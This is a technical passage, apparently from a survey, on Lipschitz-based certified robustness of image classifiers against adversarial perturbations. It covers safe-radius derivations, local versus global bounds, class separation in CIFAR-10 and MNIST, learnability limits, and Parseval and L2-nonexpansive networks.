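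The theorem differs from the safe radius of Definition 1 in two ways. First, it limits gradients throughout the ball instead of slopes from the centre. This requirement is stronger and can give a smaller radius, as in the sigmoid table. Second, it limits the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the prediction depends only on such differences. Adding the same steep function to every score raises α but leaves the differences, the predictions and the theorem's radius unchanged. For a linear classifier, the theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary.

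Hein and Andriushchenko prefer a local bound because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes, so its global constant depends entirely on the transitions. Rosar Kos Lassance makes a similar argument in a thesis that allows sharp transitions away from the examples.

They also measured the difference on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the guarantee from the global constant was on average 21% to 69% of the local one, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10 it was 13% to 24%, so the local guarantee was up to about eight times as large. They expected the difference to grow in deeper networks, where a global bound multiplies the constants of many layers.

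Even a local guarantee can be far smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko tested three kernel classifiers, which score an image by its similarity to the training images. On MNIST, attacks needed average L2 perturbations between 1.91 and 3.12 to change the class, while the guarantees averaged between 0.037 and 0.058. The classifier with the largest guarantee also needed the smallest perturbation, so the guarantees didn't rank the three correctly by resistance to attack. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the low guarantees to a loose bound on the gradients.

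### The certificate from a global constant

If a function has a known global Lipschitz constant L, its slope limit holds at every radius. The cap r disappears, and the safe radius in L2 is

m / (√2·L).

Brau and colleagues give the general form for a function that uses the same L_p norm for inputs and scores. The factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the factor for L∞ is 2. Once L is known, one forward pass gives the gap and therefore the certificate, with no need to choose a radius or search around the input.

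*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves a variant with a separate constant K_i for each class score. Within distance t, the score of class i can rise by at most K_i·t, and the score of the predicted class y can fall by at most K_y·t. The prediction is therefore safe at distance t if

F_y(x) > F_i(x) + (K_i + K_y)·t for every other class i.

If every class has the constant L, the per-class bound gives a radius of m/(2L), which is smaller than m/(√2·L) because the proof allows both scores to change at their maximum rates at once. The per-class bound gives a larger radius if K_i + K_y is below √2·L for the classes that matter, which can happen if some other class makes L large.

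In the ResNet-56 example of Brau and colleagues, the ordinary network's gap of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. By the derivation above, any α that holds at a radius slightly beyond this distance must be at least 146/√2, or about 103. For the network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius of 0.24 corresponds to a gap of about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ordinary network's.

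The certificate equals the boundary distance only if the lead shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. For a two-class network with a single score, the gradient must have length exactly L along the shortest path. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, which they call signed distance classifiers. In most networks the gradient is shorter along much of the path, so the certificate is smaller than the boundary distance.

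An error in L has the opposite effect, because the formula divides by L. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for globally robust networks and found exploitable flaws in the original implementation. The theorem behind it was correct, but in one demonstration the implementation certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

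### Letting the radius and the slope vary together

In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) use the structure of ReLU networks in a method that falls between computing one global constant and searching over balls. The method relies on the fact that many units of such a network output zero for any given input. In the two-layer MNIST network they examined, at most half the units in each layer were active. While a unit stays inactive, its weights have no effect on the output, so they can be deleted before computing the slope.

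A unit with weights w and bias b is inactive at input t if w·t + b is at most 0. It stays inactive as long as t moves no further than |w·t + b|/‖w‖₂. Muthukumar and Sulam ignore the s inactive units for which this distance is largest. This is justified within a radius equal to the smallest distance among those s units. The slope limit is the spectral norm of the remaining weight matrix. Ignoring more units can lower the slope limit, but it also shrinks the radius because the added units are closer to activating.

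The certificate again takes the smaller of two limits:

min( r(s), m / (2·‖A‖₂·l(s)) ),

where r(s) is the radius, l(s) is the slope of the layers before the last, and ‖A‖₂ is the spectral norm of the last layer's weights. The slope condition is that of Definition 1 at a single point, with the added requirement that the ignored units stay inactive. The proof uses a factor of 2 that is valid for every output norm. In L2, √2 would be enough, so the second term could be about 41% larger.

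For example, suppose a layer has three units with mutually perpendicular weight vectors, so the spectral norm is the length of the longest one. The first unit is active, and its weight vector has length 1. The second is inactive, with length 4 and distance 0.6 from activation. The third is also inactive, with length 2 and distance 0.2 from activation. The score gap is 1.6, and ‖A‖₂ = 1.

| Units ignored | Radius r(s) | Slope l(s) | Gap divided by twice the slope | Certified radius |
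|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Keeping every unit gives the global certificate. Ignoring every inactive unit gives the lowest slope, but the one closest to activating then limits the radius. Ignoring only some of the inactive units gives the best certificate, which is twice as large as either of the others.

In a network with several layers, each layer has its own number of ignored units, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid trying them all by guessing a perturbation size. At each layer, they ignore every unit that is certain to stay inactive under the largest change that can reach that layer. They then multiply the slopes of the layers and check whether the score gap is large enough for the guessed size. A binary search finds the largest size that passes.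 They prove that no other choice of ignored units would certify a size that fails this check.

The resulting certificate is never smaller than the global one computed from the same matrices. The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They compared the method with FastLip and RecurJac, which also bound local slopes. For networks trained with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, the method certified the most MNIST images and was among the best on SVHN. For networks trained without the penalty, RecurJac certified more. The method was much faster than the other two. It was computed only for fully connected networks, and convolutional ones were left to later work.

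### What the slope alone leaves out

The value of α by itself doesn't determine how robust a classifier is, because the safe radius also depends on the gap. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show this by dividing all the scores by a number T, an operation called temperature scaling that adjusts how confident a network appears. The gap becomes m/T and the Lipschitz constant L/T, so T cancels:

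(m/T) / (√2·L/T) = m / (√2·L).

Scaling down the scores can also make α as small as we like without making the classifier harder to fool. In the earlier example with m = 0.8 and α = 2, dividing the scores by 10 gives m = 0.08 and α = 0.2, and the safe radius is still 0.283. Chiron and colleagues conclude that a network becomes more robust only if training limits its slope, and their method adjusts that limit during training.

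Rescaling has a less simple effect on softmax outputs, which Lassance and colleagues use, because dividing the scores by T before softmax doesn't divide the outputs by T. The sigmoid is the two-class case. If we stretch it to σ(x/10), the boundary stays at 0 and the data point at −10 is still 10 away from it. The output there rises from almost 0 to 0.269, so its distance to the threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.231. The steepest slope falls much more, from 0.25 to 0.025, so the safe radius from the global constant rises from 2.0 to 9.2, although no prediction has changed. The original curve gives a smaller radius because its output is already close to its limit of 0 at the data point, so a steeper transition increases the slope but hardly increases the gap. Comparing two networks by the slopes of their softmax outputs can therefore reflect the scale of their scores as well as their robustness.

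A large safe radius doesn't make a classifier accurate. A constant function with one score higher than the rest has an infinite safe radius, but it predicts the same class for every input. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10% at every perturbation size.

Using a single α for the whole training set also loses detail, because the example with the steepest slope determines it. To compute a safe radius for one image, it is better to apply Definition 1 with that image as the only point in R. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one from the shared α, and it may be much larger.

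### Bounded change, unchanged class and limited slope

Besides the slope condition and the fixed cap on the change in output, Casadio and colleagues consider "classification robustness", which requires the correct class to have the largest score throughout the ball. Unlike the other two conditions, it therefore requires a correct prediction. The table shows what each condition implies, with changes in output measured in the L2 norm.

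| Condition within radius r of x | Consequence for the output | Consequence for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope: change at most α‖ε‖ | Change is below αr | Unchanged within min(r, m/(√2·α)) |
| Bounded change: change at most δ | No limit on the slope | Unchanged throughout if m > √2·δ |
| Correct class throughout | No limit on the change or the slope | Unchanged throughout |

A slope limit or a cap guarantees an unchanged class only if the gap is large enough, and an unchanged class does not imply a slope limit or a cap. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. A small perturbation that lowers the probability to 49% can change the prediction to a 9, even though the output has hardly changed. A perturbation that raises it to 91% changes the output a lot but leaves the class the same.

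They argue that a small output change that switches the class is acceptable for an ambiguous image, but a large output change that keeps the class is not, so they prefer the conditions on the output. Requiring the class to stay the same also becomes contradictory if two training images of different classes are closer together than the required radii allow. However, an attacker who only needs a different class succeeds only in the first case. The safe radius accounts for this by being small for an image with a small score gap.

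The choice matters in training because the predicted class stays constant until it jumps, so it gives training no gradient to follow. A common substitute is to require the correct class's probability to stay above a threshold such as 0.52, since a probability above one half is always the largest. The slope and the cap both have usable gradients, but they need extra numbers. Casadio and colleagues consider the slope limit the hardest to interpret because it relates a distance between images to a distance between outputs, and the two have no natural common scale.

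Their verification results show how much those numbers matter. They used a radius of 0.1 in L∞, a slope limit of 10 and a cap of 10. A slope of 10 within a radius of 0.1 allows a change of at most 1, a tenth of what the cap allows. The advantage of slope training in meeting the cap may therefore come partly from the stricter numbers, not only from the form of the condition. The same difference may explain the results for the class. On 200 test images from each collection, the verifier Marabou proved that the correct class won throughout the ball for these shares:

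| Training | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability above 0.52 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Cap on the change | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Slope limit | 34.0% | 4.5% |

The network trained for the cap met it on most clothing images, but this rarely guaranteed that the class would stay the same. In L∞, if each score can change by up to 10, the guarantee requires a gap above 20, whereas a change of up to 1 requires a gap above 2. The slope-trained networks never fully met their slope limit, so it gave them no such guarantee, but training towards it evidently prevented more scores from crossing. Casadio and colleagues note that their theory, which leaves out the gap, doesn't predict this result.

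The condition on the class doesn't apply to a network that isn't a classifier. The glider controllers of Kessler and colleagues output a position for the glider's centre of mass, which determines how it pitches, so there is no runner-up or score gap. The safe radius needs a different numerator, such as the largest error τ in the control setting that the glider can tolerate, which gives min(r, τ/α) for a single output. Kessler and colleagues trained for a slope limit because it is stronger than a cap. In each round of training, they searched around every data point for the perturbation with the steepest slope and added the highest slope they found to the loss.

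Kessler and colleagues then checked whether the gliders would follow a straight target path. One property required the controller to pitch the glider down whenever it was more than a certain distance above the path. With slope training, the smallest distance at which the verifier could prove this fell from 46 to 30, but the corresponding distance below the path stayed at 42. They consider both bands too wide to be useful. A separate calculation covered every position the glider could reach from a narrow range of starting heights. After 20 seconds, the glider was always within 2 units of the path with the slope-trained controller, but not with the ordinary one. Kessler and colleagues caution that the slope-trained network may have learned the control task better, in which case its smaller slope would not be the whole explanation.

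## Distances between classes and the slopes they permit

Two correctly classified examples of different classes can't both have a safe radius of more than half the distance between them, because the balls around them would overlap. The data therefore limit how robust an accurate classifier can be, whatever its architecture. If the outputs have a fixed scale, the data also limit how small the classifier's slope can be.

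### The slope between two examples

Suppose a classifier gives one-hot outputs at two training examples x and x′, which belong to different classes and lie a distance d apart. The two outputs differ by 1 in two entries, so their L∞ distance is 1. Under a global slope limit α, the output can change by at most αd between the examples, which requires

α ≥ 1/d.

If we measure the outputs in L2, the bound rises to √2/d.

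Definition 1 restricts only the slopes from data points, but it gives the same bound whenever the radius r exceeds d/2, because the midpoint between x and x′ then lies in both balls. The output changes by at most αd/2 between the midpoint and each of the two points, so αd must again be at least 1. If r is d/2 or less, the balls don't overlap and the pair doesn't limit α.

Let D again be the smallest distance between two training examples of different classes. Among all functions with one-hot outputs on the training set, the lowest possible slope is 0 up to r = D/2, where the nearest-neighbour classifier attains it. At every larger radius it is 1/D. The following scores attain that value:

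F_i(x) = max(0, 1 − dist(x, class i)/D),

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest training example of class i. At an example of class i, the score of class i is 1 and all the others are 0. Moving the input by some amount changes its distance to a class by at most that amount, so no score has a slope above 1/D.

A slope limit below 1/D rules out one-hot outputs but still allows correct predictions. With α = 1 and d = 0.2, the outputs at the two examples can be (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which are both correct. The score gap is 0.2, so the safe radius for L∞ outputs is 0.2/(2 · 1) = 0.1. One-hot outputs have a gap of 1 but require a slope of 5, so their safe radius is the same, 1/(2 · 5) = 0.1.

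Lassance and colleagues argue that a small global limit will "prevent the training error from converging to zero". This is true of the error measured against one-hot labels, but not of the share of misclassified examples. Prach and Lampert, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks with a global L2 constant of 1 to fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set. They could certify one of these networks within a radius of 1 around almost every training image.

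### Measured distances between images

Lassance and colleagues measured how often training images conflict with a slope limit in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They compared all pairs of images from different classes and assumed one-hot outputs, so a pair conflicts with a limit α if the L∞ distance between its images is below 1/α. They concluded that a global limit has to be large, "e.g., greater than 4", to permit an exact fit. At α = 4, the conflicting pairs are those closer than 0.25.

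Close pairs of images from different classes are very rare. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.1 billion pairs from different classes, so one pair is about 10⁻⁹ of the total. But a global slope limit must hold for every pair, so a single close pair is enough to rule it out.

In their second measurement, Lassance and colleagues count only conflicting pairs closer than a distance d, set to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They interpret d as roughly 2r, which agrees with the midpoint argument. Each curve is flat at first and falls as α grows. They state in the paper that all pairs within d violate the slope limit in the flat part, but Rosar Kos Lassance states in the thesis that they all satisfy it.

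The paper's description is correct. The curve counts violations, and a pair violates the limit if it is closer than 1/α. While α is below 1/d, every pair closer than d violates the limit, so the count doesn't change with α. The flat part ends at α = 2 for d = 0.5 and at α = 3.3 for d = 0.3. If all the pairs satisfied the limit, the curve would be at zero there. The height of the flat part is therefore the share of pairs closer than d, which Lassance and colleagues describe as negligible at d = 0.3. At a radius of 0.15, almost no pair prevents a function from fitting the labels exactly with a small slope around each example.

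In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of a different class. For each dataset, the table gives the smallest of these distances (D), the usual attack size, and the slope 1/D that one-hot outputs would need. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

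| Collection | Attack size | Smallest train–train distance D | Smallest test–train distance | 1/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 4.7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 10.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 5.6 |

In all four datasets, D is at least three times the attack size, so balls of that radius around training images of different classes don't overlap.

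The slope of 4.7 for CIFAR-10 agrees with the "greater than 4" of the 2019 paper if both studies use the same pixel scale. Yang and colleagues equate their attack size of 0.031 with 8/255, so their colour values run from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.212 is 54 of the 255 brightness steps. The slopes that Lassance and colleagues plot start at 1, which fits the same scale because no two images on it are more than 1 apart and every pair therefore needs a slope of at least 1. Many networks instead receive colour values divided by their standard deviation, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, which would make the distances about four times as large and the required slopes about a quarter as large.

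The closest pair is unusually close. On average, a CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from the nearest image of another class, which corresponds to a slope of only 2.1.

Yang and colleagues removed a few images before they calculated these minimums. SVHN contained one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and one very noisy image. Without these three of the 73,257 training images, the smallest distance is 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two others were very noisy. A single labelling error can determine D for a whole dataset, because a duplicate with two different labels makes D equal to 0. No finite slope then permits an exact fit, and no classifier can match both labels.

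Other kinds of data are less clearly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports on 13 further data sets. In five of them, some examples with nearly identical features had different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to two values. Separating the classes in those five would require removing 3% to 32% of the examples.

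### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. The condition applies to every input that can occur, not only those in a sample. They prove that every r-separated distribution has a classifier that is always correct, has a slope of at most 1/r around every input, and keeps its prediction under perturbations up to size r. Their slope condition is Definition 1 with the L∞ norm for the outputs.

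Let X_i be the set of all possible inputs of class i, and define the scores

F_i(x) = −dist(x, X_i)/r.

The class closest to x has the largest score. Moving x by a perturbation ε changes its distance to any set by at most ‖ε‖, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most ‖ε‖/r, which proves the slope limit.

An input x of class y is at distance 0 from X_y, so F_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at most −2 and the score gap is at least 2. With a slope of 1/r, the safe radius for L∞ outputs is at least 2/(2 · 1/r) = r. At a distance of exactly r from x, two scores can tie.

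If two classes are exactly 2r apart, no correct classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r for all inputs. If we treat the CIFAR-10 training set as the whole distribution, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. The slope 1/r is 9.4, twice the 4.7 for one-hot outputs, because the guaranteed score gap is twice as large.

The theorem states the slope limit only locally, but the function in the proof satisfies it everywhere. So separated classes are also compatible with a global limit, as long as the scores can have any scale. A local limit allows more functions, but it doesn't raise the best possible safe radius.

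Yang and colleagues use the theorem to dispute the view that robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which any highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy. The classes in that distribution overlap, and the result applies only to perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class averages. The perturbations used in attacks on images are much smaller than the distances in the table.

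Even where classes touch, the unavoidable loss may be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare robust classifiers for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which predicts the likelier class at each input. They show that for attacks of size ε, the distance between the two in input space is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. The result requires a set of candidate classifiers rich enough to follow a complicated boundary.

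### Why existence does not imply learnability

The step from the measured distances to the theorem is uncertain because the distances come from samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close images of different classes must be rare if none appear in the test sets. For CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. A standard statistical bound then gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of new images are closer than that to a training image of another class. But the bound covers only distances to the 50,000 images in this training set, and a larger set would contain closer ones.

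Yang and colleagues also repeated the measurement with random labels. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that real classes are better separated than random groups of images. But both values are still more than twice the attack size, so the theorem would give a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for these randomly labelled samples, even though nobody can predict random labels on new images. The average distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 image with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of the measured separation therefore reflects how far apart photographs are in the L∞ norm, where a large difference in one colour value is enough to make two images distant.

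The function in the proof also can't be computed in practice, because it uses the distance to every possible input of each class. Yang and colleagues checked that ordinary networks could represent a robust classifier by training some on the test images as well. The CIFAR-10 network reached 99.99% accuracy under attack at radius 0.031. Networks that hadn't seen the test images were far less accurate under attack on those images than on the training images, so the main difficulty appears to be generalisation, not capacity.

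Prach and Lampert prove that this difficulty can be insurmountable. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem states that for any number n of training examples there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method always finds a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy.
- Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family.

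In the proof, each input consists of d numbers. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they represent a corner of a cube. A fixed rule φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to each corner, and the family contains one problem for every possible rule. The last number is the label times a tiny constant δ.

An accurate classifier needs only the sign of the last number, but an attacker can set that number to 0 with a perturbation of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the corner instead. It can round the first d − 1 numbers back to ±1 and apply φ, which works for any perturbation smaller than 1. But the label of one corner gives no information about the others, so a learner can only guess the labels of corners missing from the training set.

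Prach and Lampert choose d so that most corners are missing from the training data. For n = 1,000, d is 17 and the cube has 65,536 corners, of which the training data contains at most 1.5%. The learner classifies the rest correctly half the time on average, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.8%.

This example satisfies the separation condition of Yang and colleagues. Inputs with different labels lie at different corners, which are at least 2 apart, so the classes are r-separated with r = 1. A correct classifier with a slope of 1 and a safe radius of 1 exists, but no method can learn it from n examples.

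Prach and Lampert show that if some classifier is robust to L∞ perturbations of size δ and all d input values lie between 0 and 1, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at size δ/2. Here ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, this number of examples has more than 4,600 digits. Real images vary in far fewer ways than the formula allows for. Prach and Lampert estimate about 28 effective dimensions from the distances between CIFAR-10 images, but it would still take more than 10³¹ images to bring nearest neighbours within a distance of about 1.

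Robustness can require extra data even in simpler problems. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a linear classifier can separate robustly. For some of these distributions, the expected ordinary error after n examples is of order 1/n, but the expected robust error is at least of order d/n, where d is the dimension of the data.

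Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified 85% of test images correctly. They then combined these components with the first 16, leaving out those in between. Ordinary accuracy was 86%, but certified robust accuracy was only 35%, compared with 62% on the complete images. CIFAR-10 contains useful features that are too small for a robust classifier to use, though the results don't show that its remaining features are as hard to learn as the random rule.

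One experiment measured the effect of the amount of data directly by training networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points. Longer training on the same data helped much less.

The gain can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve had already flattened. Adding images from generative models continued the gain on CIFAR-10, but with diminishing returns unless the network was also made larger. Larger networks need more data. In *LipNeXt* (2026), a larger network had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified robust accuracy, which the paper attributes to the small training set.

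Brau and colleagues describe similar limits for accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% accuracy under attack. They estimate that current methods level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

### A different radius for each example

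Both Definition 1 and r-separation use one radius for all the data, so the closest pair of examples determines it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) argue in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* that a single radius is too crude. In their example, two points A and B of different classes are close together, while a third point C is far from any point of the other class. A large radius makes the balls around A and B overlap, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both points. A radius small enough to prevent this overlap requires much less robustness at C than is possible.

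The measurements of Yang and colleagues indicate how much smaller the radius must be when it is the same for every training image. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps each training image's label up to half the distance to the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10 this half-distance averages 0.24, while a single radius for all training images can't exceed 0.106. On SVHN the two values are 0.132 and 0.047. On MNIST they are closer, at 0.495 and 0.369.

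Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri replace the balls with regions that depend on the data. The region of an input x contains every point closer to x than to any input whose more likely class is different. Their ideal classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur, and elsewhere it gives the same prediction as at the nearest point where data can occur. They prove that it is as accurate as the Bayes classifier even when the prediction must stay the same throughout each region. No equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input.

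They also show that some simple methods approach this ideal as the data grow. One method takes a vote among the k nearest of n training examples, where k must grow faster than log n but more slowly than n. If k grows only as fast as log n, the vote can converge to the best ordinary accuracy without becoming robust throughout the regions. These results hold in the limit of unlimited data and don't remove the need for very large samples.

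*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a similar criterion that keeps the balls but varies their size. A classifier should give a constant prediction in a ball around x if a Bayes classifier with the widest possible margins does. The Bayes classifier is unknown, so this criterion can't be calculated directly from a sample, and the paper also proposes a substitute based on the data. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks by choosing a separate perturbation size for each training image. This gave a better trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy than a fixed size.

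## Parseval and L2-nonexpansive networks: limiting the slope everywhere

Two early training methods limited the slope at every input and over every distance, rather than adapting the limit to the data with a separate radius for each example. This is Definition 1 with R equal to the whole input space and r = ∞. Parseval networks (2017) encourage the limit with a penalty on the weights, while L2-nonexpansive networks (2018) build it into the layers. Both aim for an L2 slope of at most 1 in each layer they restrict, since a chain of such layers also has a slope of at most 1.

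### The Parseval penalty

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalise the weight matrix W of each hidden layer by

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the weight of the penalty, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. In that case WᵀW = I, so for any two inputs x and x′

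‖Wx − Wx′‖₂² = (x − x′)ᵀWᵀW(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂².

The layer preserves every distance, so its slope is exactly 1. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every distance. Its penalty is lowest when its rows, instead of its columns, are perpendicular and have length 1. It then preserves distances in the directions its rows span and maps the other directions to zero, so its slope is still 1. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame.

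Minimising the penalty fully after every training update would take too long. Cisse and colleagues take a single step instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The gradient they print is half the exact gradient of the penalty, which only changes the meaning of β by a factor of two.

The 2×2 matrix W with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) stretches inputs along (1, 1) by a factor of 1.2 and shrinks inputs along (1, −1) to 0.8 of their length. These factors are its singular values, and the larger is its slope. Both rows have a length of about 1.02, so limiting their lengths would hardly reduce the slope. The slope is too high because the rows aren't perpendicular.

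The product WWᵀW has rows (1.12, 0.608) and (0.608, 1.12). With β = 0.5, one step gives a matrix with rows (0.94, −0.004) and (−0.004, 0.94), which are almost perpendicular. Its singular values are 0.936 and 0.944, and a second step brings them to 0.994 and 0.995.

Brau and colleagues point out that this step is the simplest form of Björck–Bowie orthogonalisation, a 1971 algorithm that repeats such steps to find the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Some later networks run several of these steps inside each layer to make the layer orthogonal.

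Cisse and colleagues used a much smaller β, 0.0003 for the convolutional CIFAR networks. In the example, one step with this β lowers the slope from 1.2 to 1.19984. When the slope is close to 1, each step removes a fraction 2β of its remaining distance from 1, so halving that distance takes about 1,150 steps. With their batches of 128 images, that is about three passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The ordinary loss also changes the weights during those passes.

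### Convolutions and residual sums

A convolutional layer applies one small matrix to every patch of its input. Because the patches overlap, a 3 by 3 convolution can use each input value up to nine times, which can multiply the L2 length by √9 = 3. Cisse and colleagues compensate by dividing the layer's output by the corresponding factor.

Residual networks need another change. A residual block adds its result f(x) to its input x, so its slope can reach 2 even if f has a slope of 1, and ten such blocks could reach a slope of 1,024. Parseval networks replace the sum by a weighted average,

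a·x + (1 − a)·f(x),

with a learned number a between 0 and 1. The slope is then at most a + (1 − a) = 1.

### Robustness of Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the loss. Cross-entropy has an L2 slope of at most √2 with respect to the scores. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an L2 perturbation of size ε can therefore raise the loss by at most √2·L·ε. This bound doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

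They tested the method mainly on wide residual networks, using adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They measured the size of each perturbation relative to the L2 length of the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the adversarially trained networks, they replaced half of each training batch with FGSM examples.

| Network | Unperturbed | Perturbation about 1/100 of image length | About 1/45 |
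|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval, adversarially trained | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

The penalty improved accuracy on unperturbed images, which is unusual for a robustness method. On CIFAR-100, it also raised accuracy at the 1/100 perturbation from 44.6% to 55.4%. But on CIFAR-10, its advantage over ordinary training shrank from five percentage points to two at the larger perturbation, where adversarial training helped far more. Cisse and colleagues suggest that Parseval networks mainly resist adversarial examples very close to the data.

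These are weak tests by later standards, because FGSM takes only one step and the adversarial training used the same kind of attack. The perturbations were also small. On a uniformly mid-grey image, a perturbation 1/45 of the image's length changes each colour value by less than 3/255, compared with the 8/255 that later became standard.

### Why the Parseval limit is loose

The single correction step leaves the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1 in a fully connected network and reported similar results for convolutional ones. Small errors still multiply across layers, so if each of 28 layers had a slope of 1.05, the product would be 3.9.

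Other parts of the network have no slope limit of 1. The penalty covers only hidden layers, and the last layer has ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights without fixing a maximum slope. Lassance and colleagues add that the method ignores batch normalisation, which divides each activation by its standard deviation over a batch of examples and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the learned factor is 1, this operation has a slope of 10. The CIFAR networks also take normalised colour values as input, so a slope of 1 with respect to that input is a slope of about 4 with respect to the original pixels.

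According to Lassance and colleagues, this looseness is why Parseval networks can still reach zero training loss. They estimate that fitting one-hot labels requires a slope above 4. But their estimate uses L∞ distances, while Cisse and colleagues restricted the L2 slope.

In L2, images are much further apart. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) reports that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class. At that distance, one-hot outputs after softmax require an L2 slope of only √2/4.58, or about 0.31. The loose slope limit makes the labels easier to fit, but a network that fits them may still have a fairly small L2 slope.

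### Building the limit into the layers

Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, replaced the penalty with a constraint. A nonexpansive function has a slope of at most 1. To make a layer nonexpansive, they divide its weight matrix W by √b(W). They compute the largest row sum of absolute values in WᵀW and in WWᵀ, and b(W) is the smaller of the two. Since b(W) is at least the square of W's spectral norm, the division keeps the layer's slope at or below 1.

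For the matrix in the earlier example, WᵀW has rows (1.04, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.04), so b(W) is 1.44. Dividing W by √1.44 = 1.2 changes its singular values from 1.2 and 0.8 to 1 and 0.67. The Parseval step pushes both towards 1, whereas the division only prevents them from exceeding 1, which leaves training more freedom to choose the weights. In this example b(W) equals the square of the spectral norm. When b(W) is larger than that square, the division makes the layer's slope less than 1.

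Qian and Wegman also restrict the operations that Parseval networks do not. A normalisation layer may subtract a mean but may multiply only by factors between −1 and 1. Early in training they use a penalty on b(W) because it allows larger learning rates, then switch to the strict division when training has nearly converged.

### Keeping distances from collapsing

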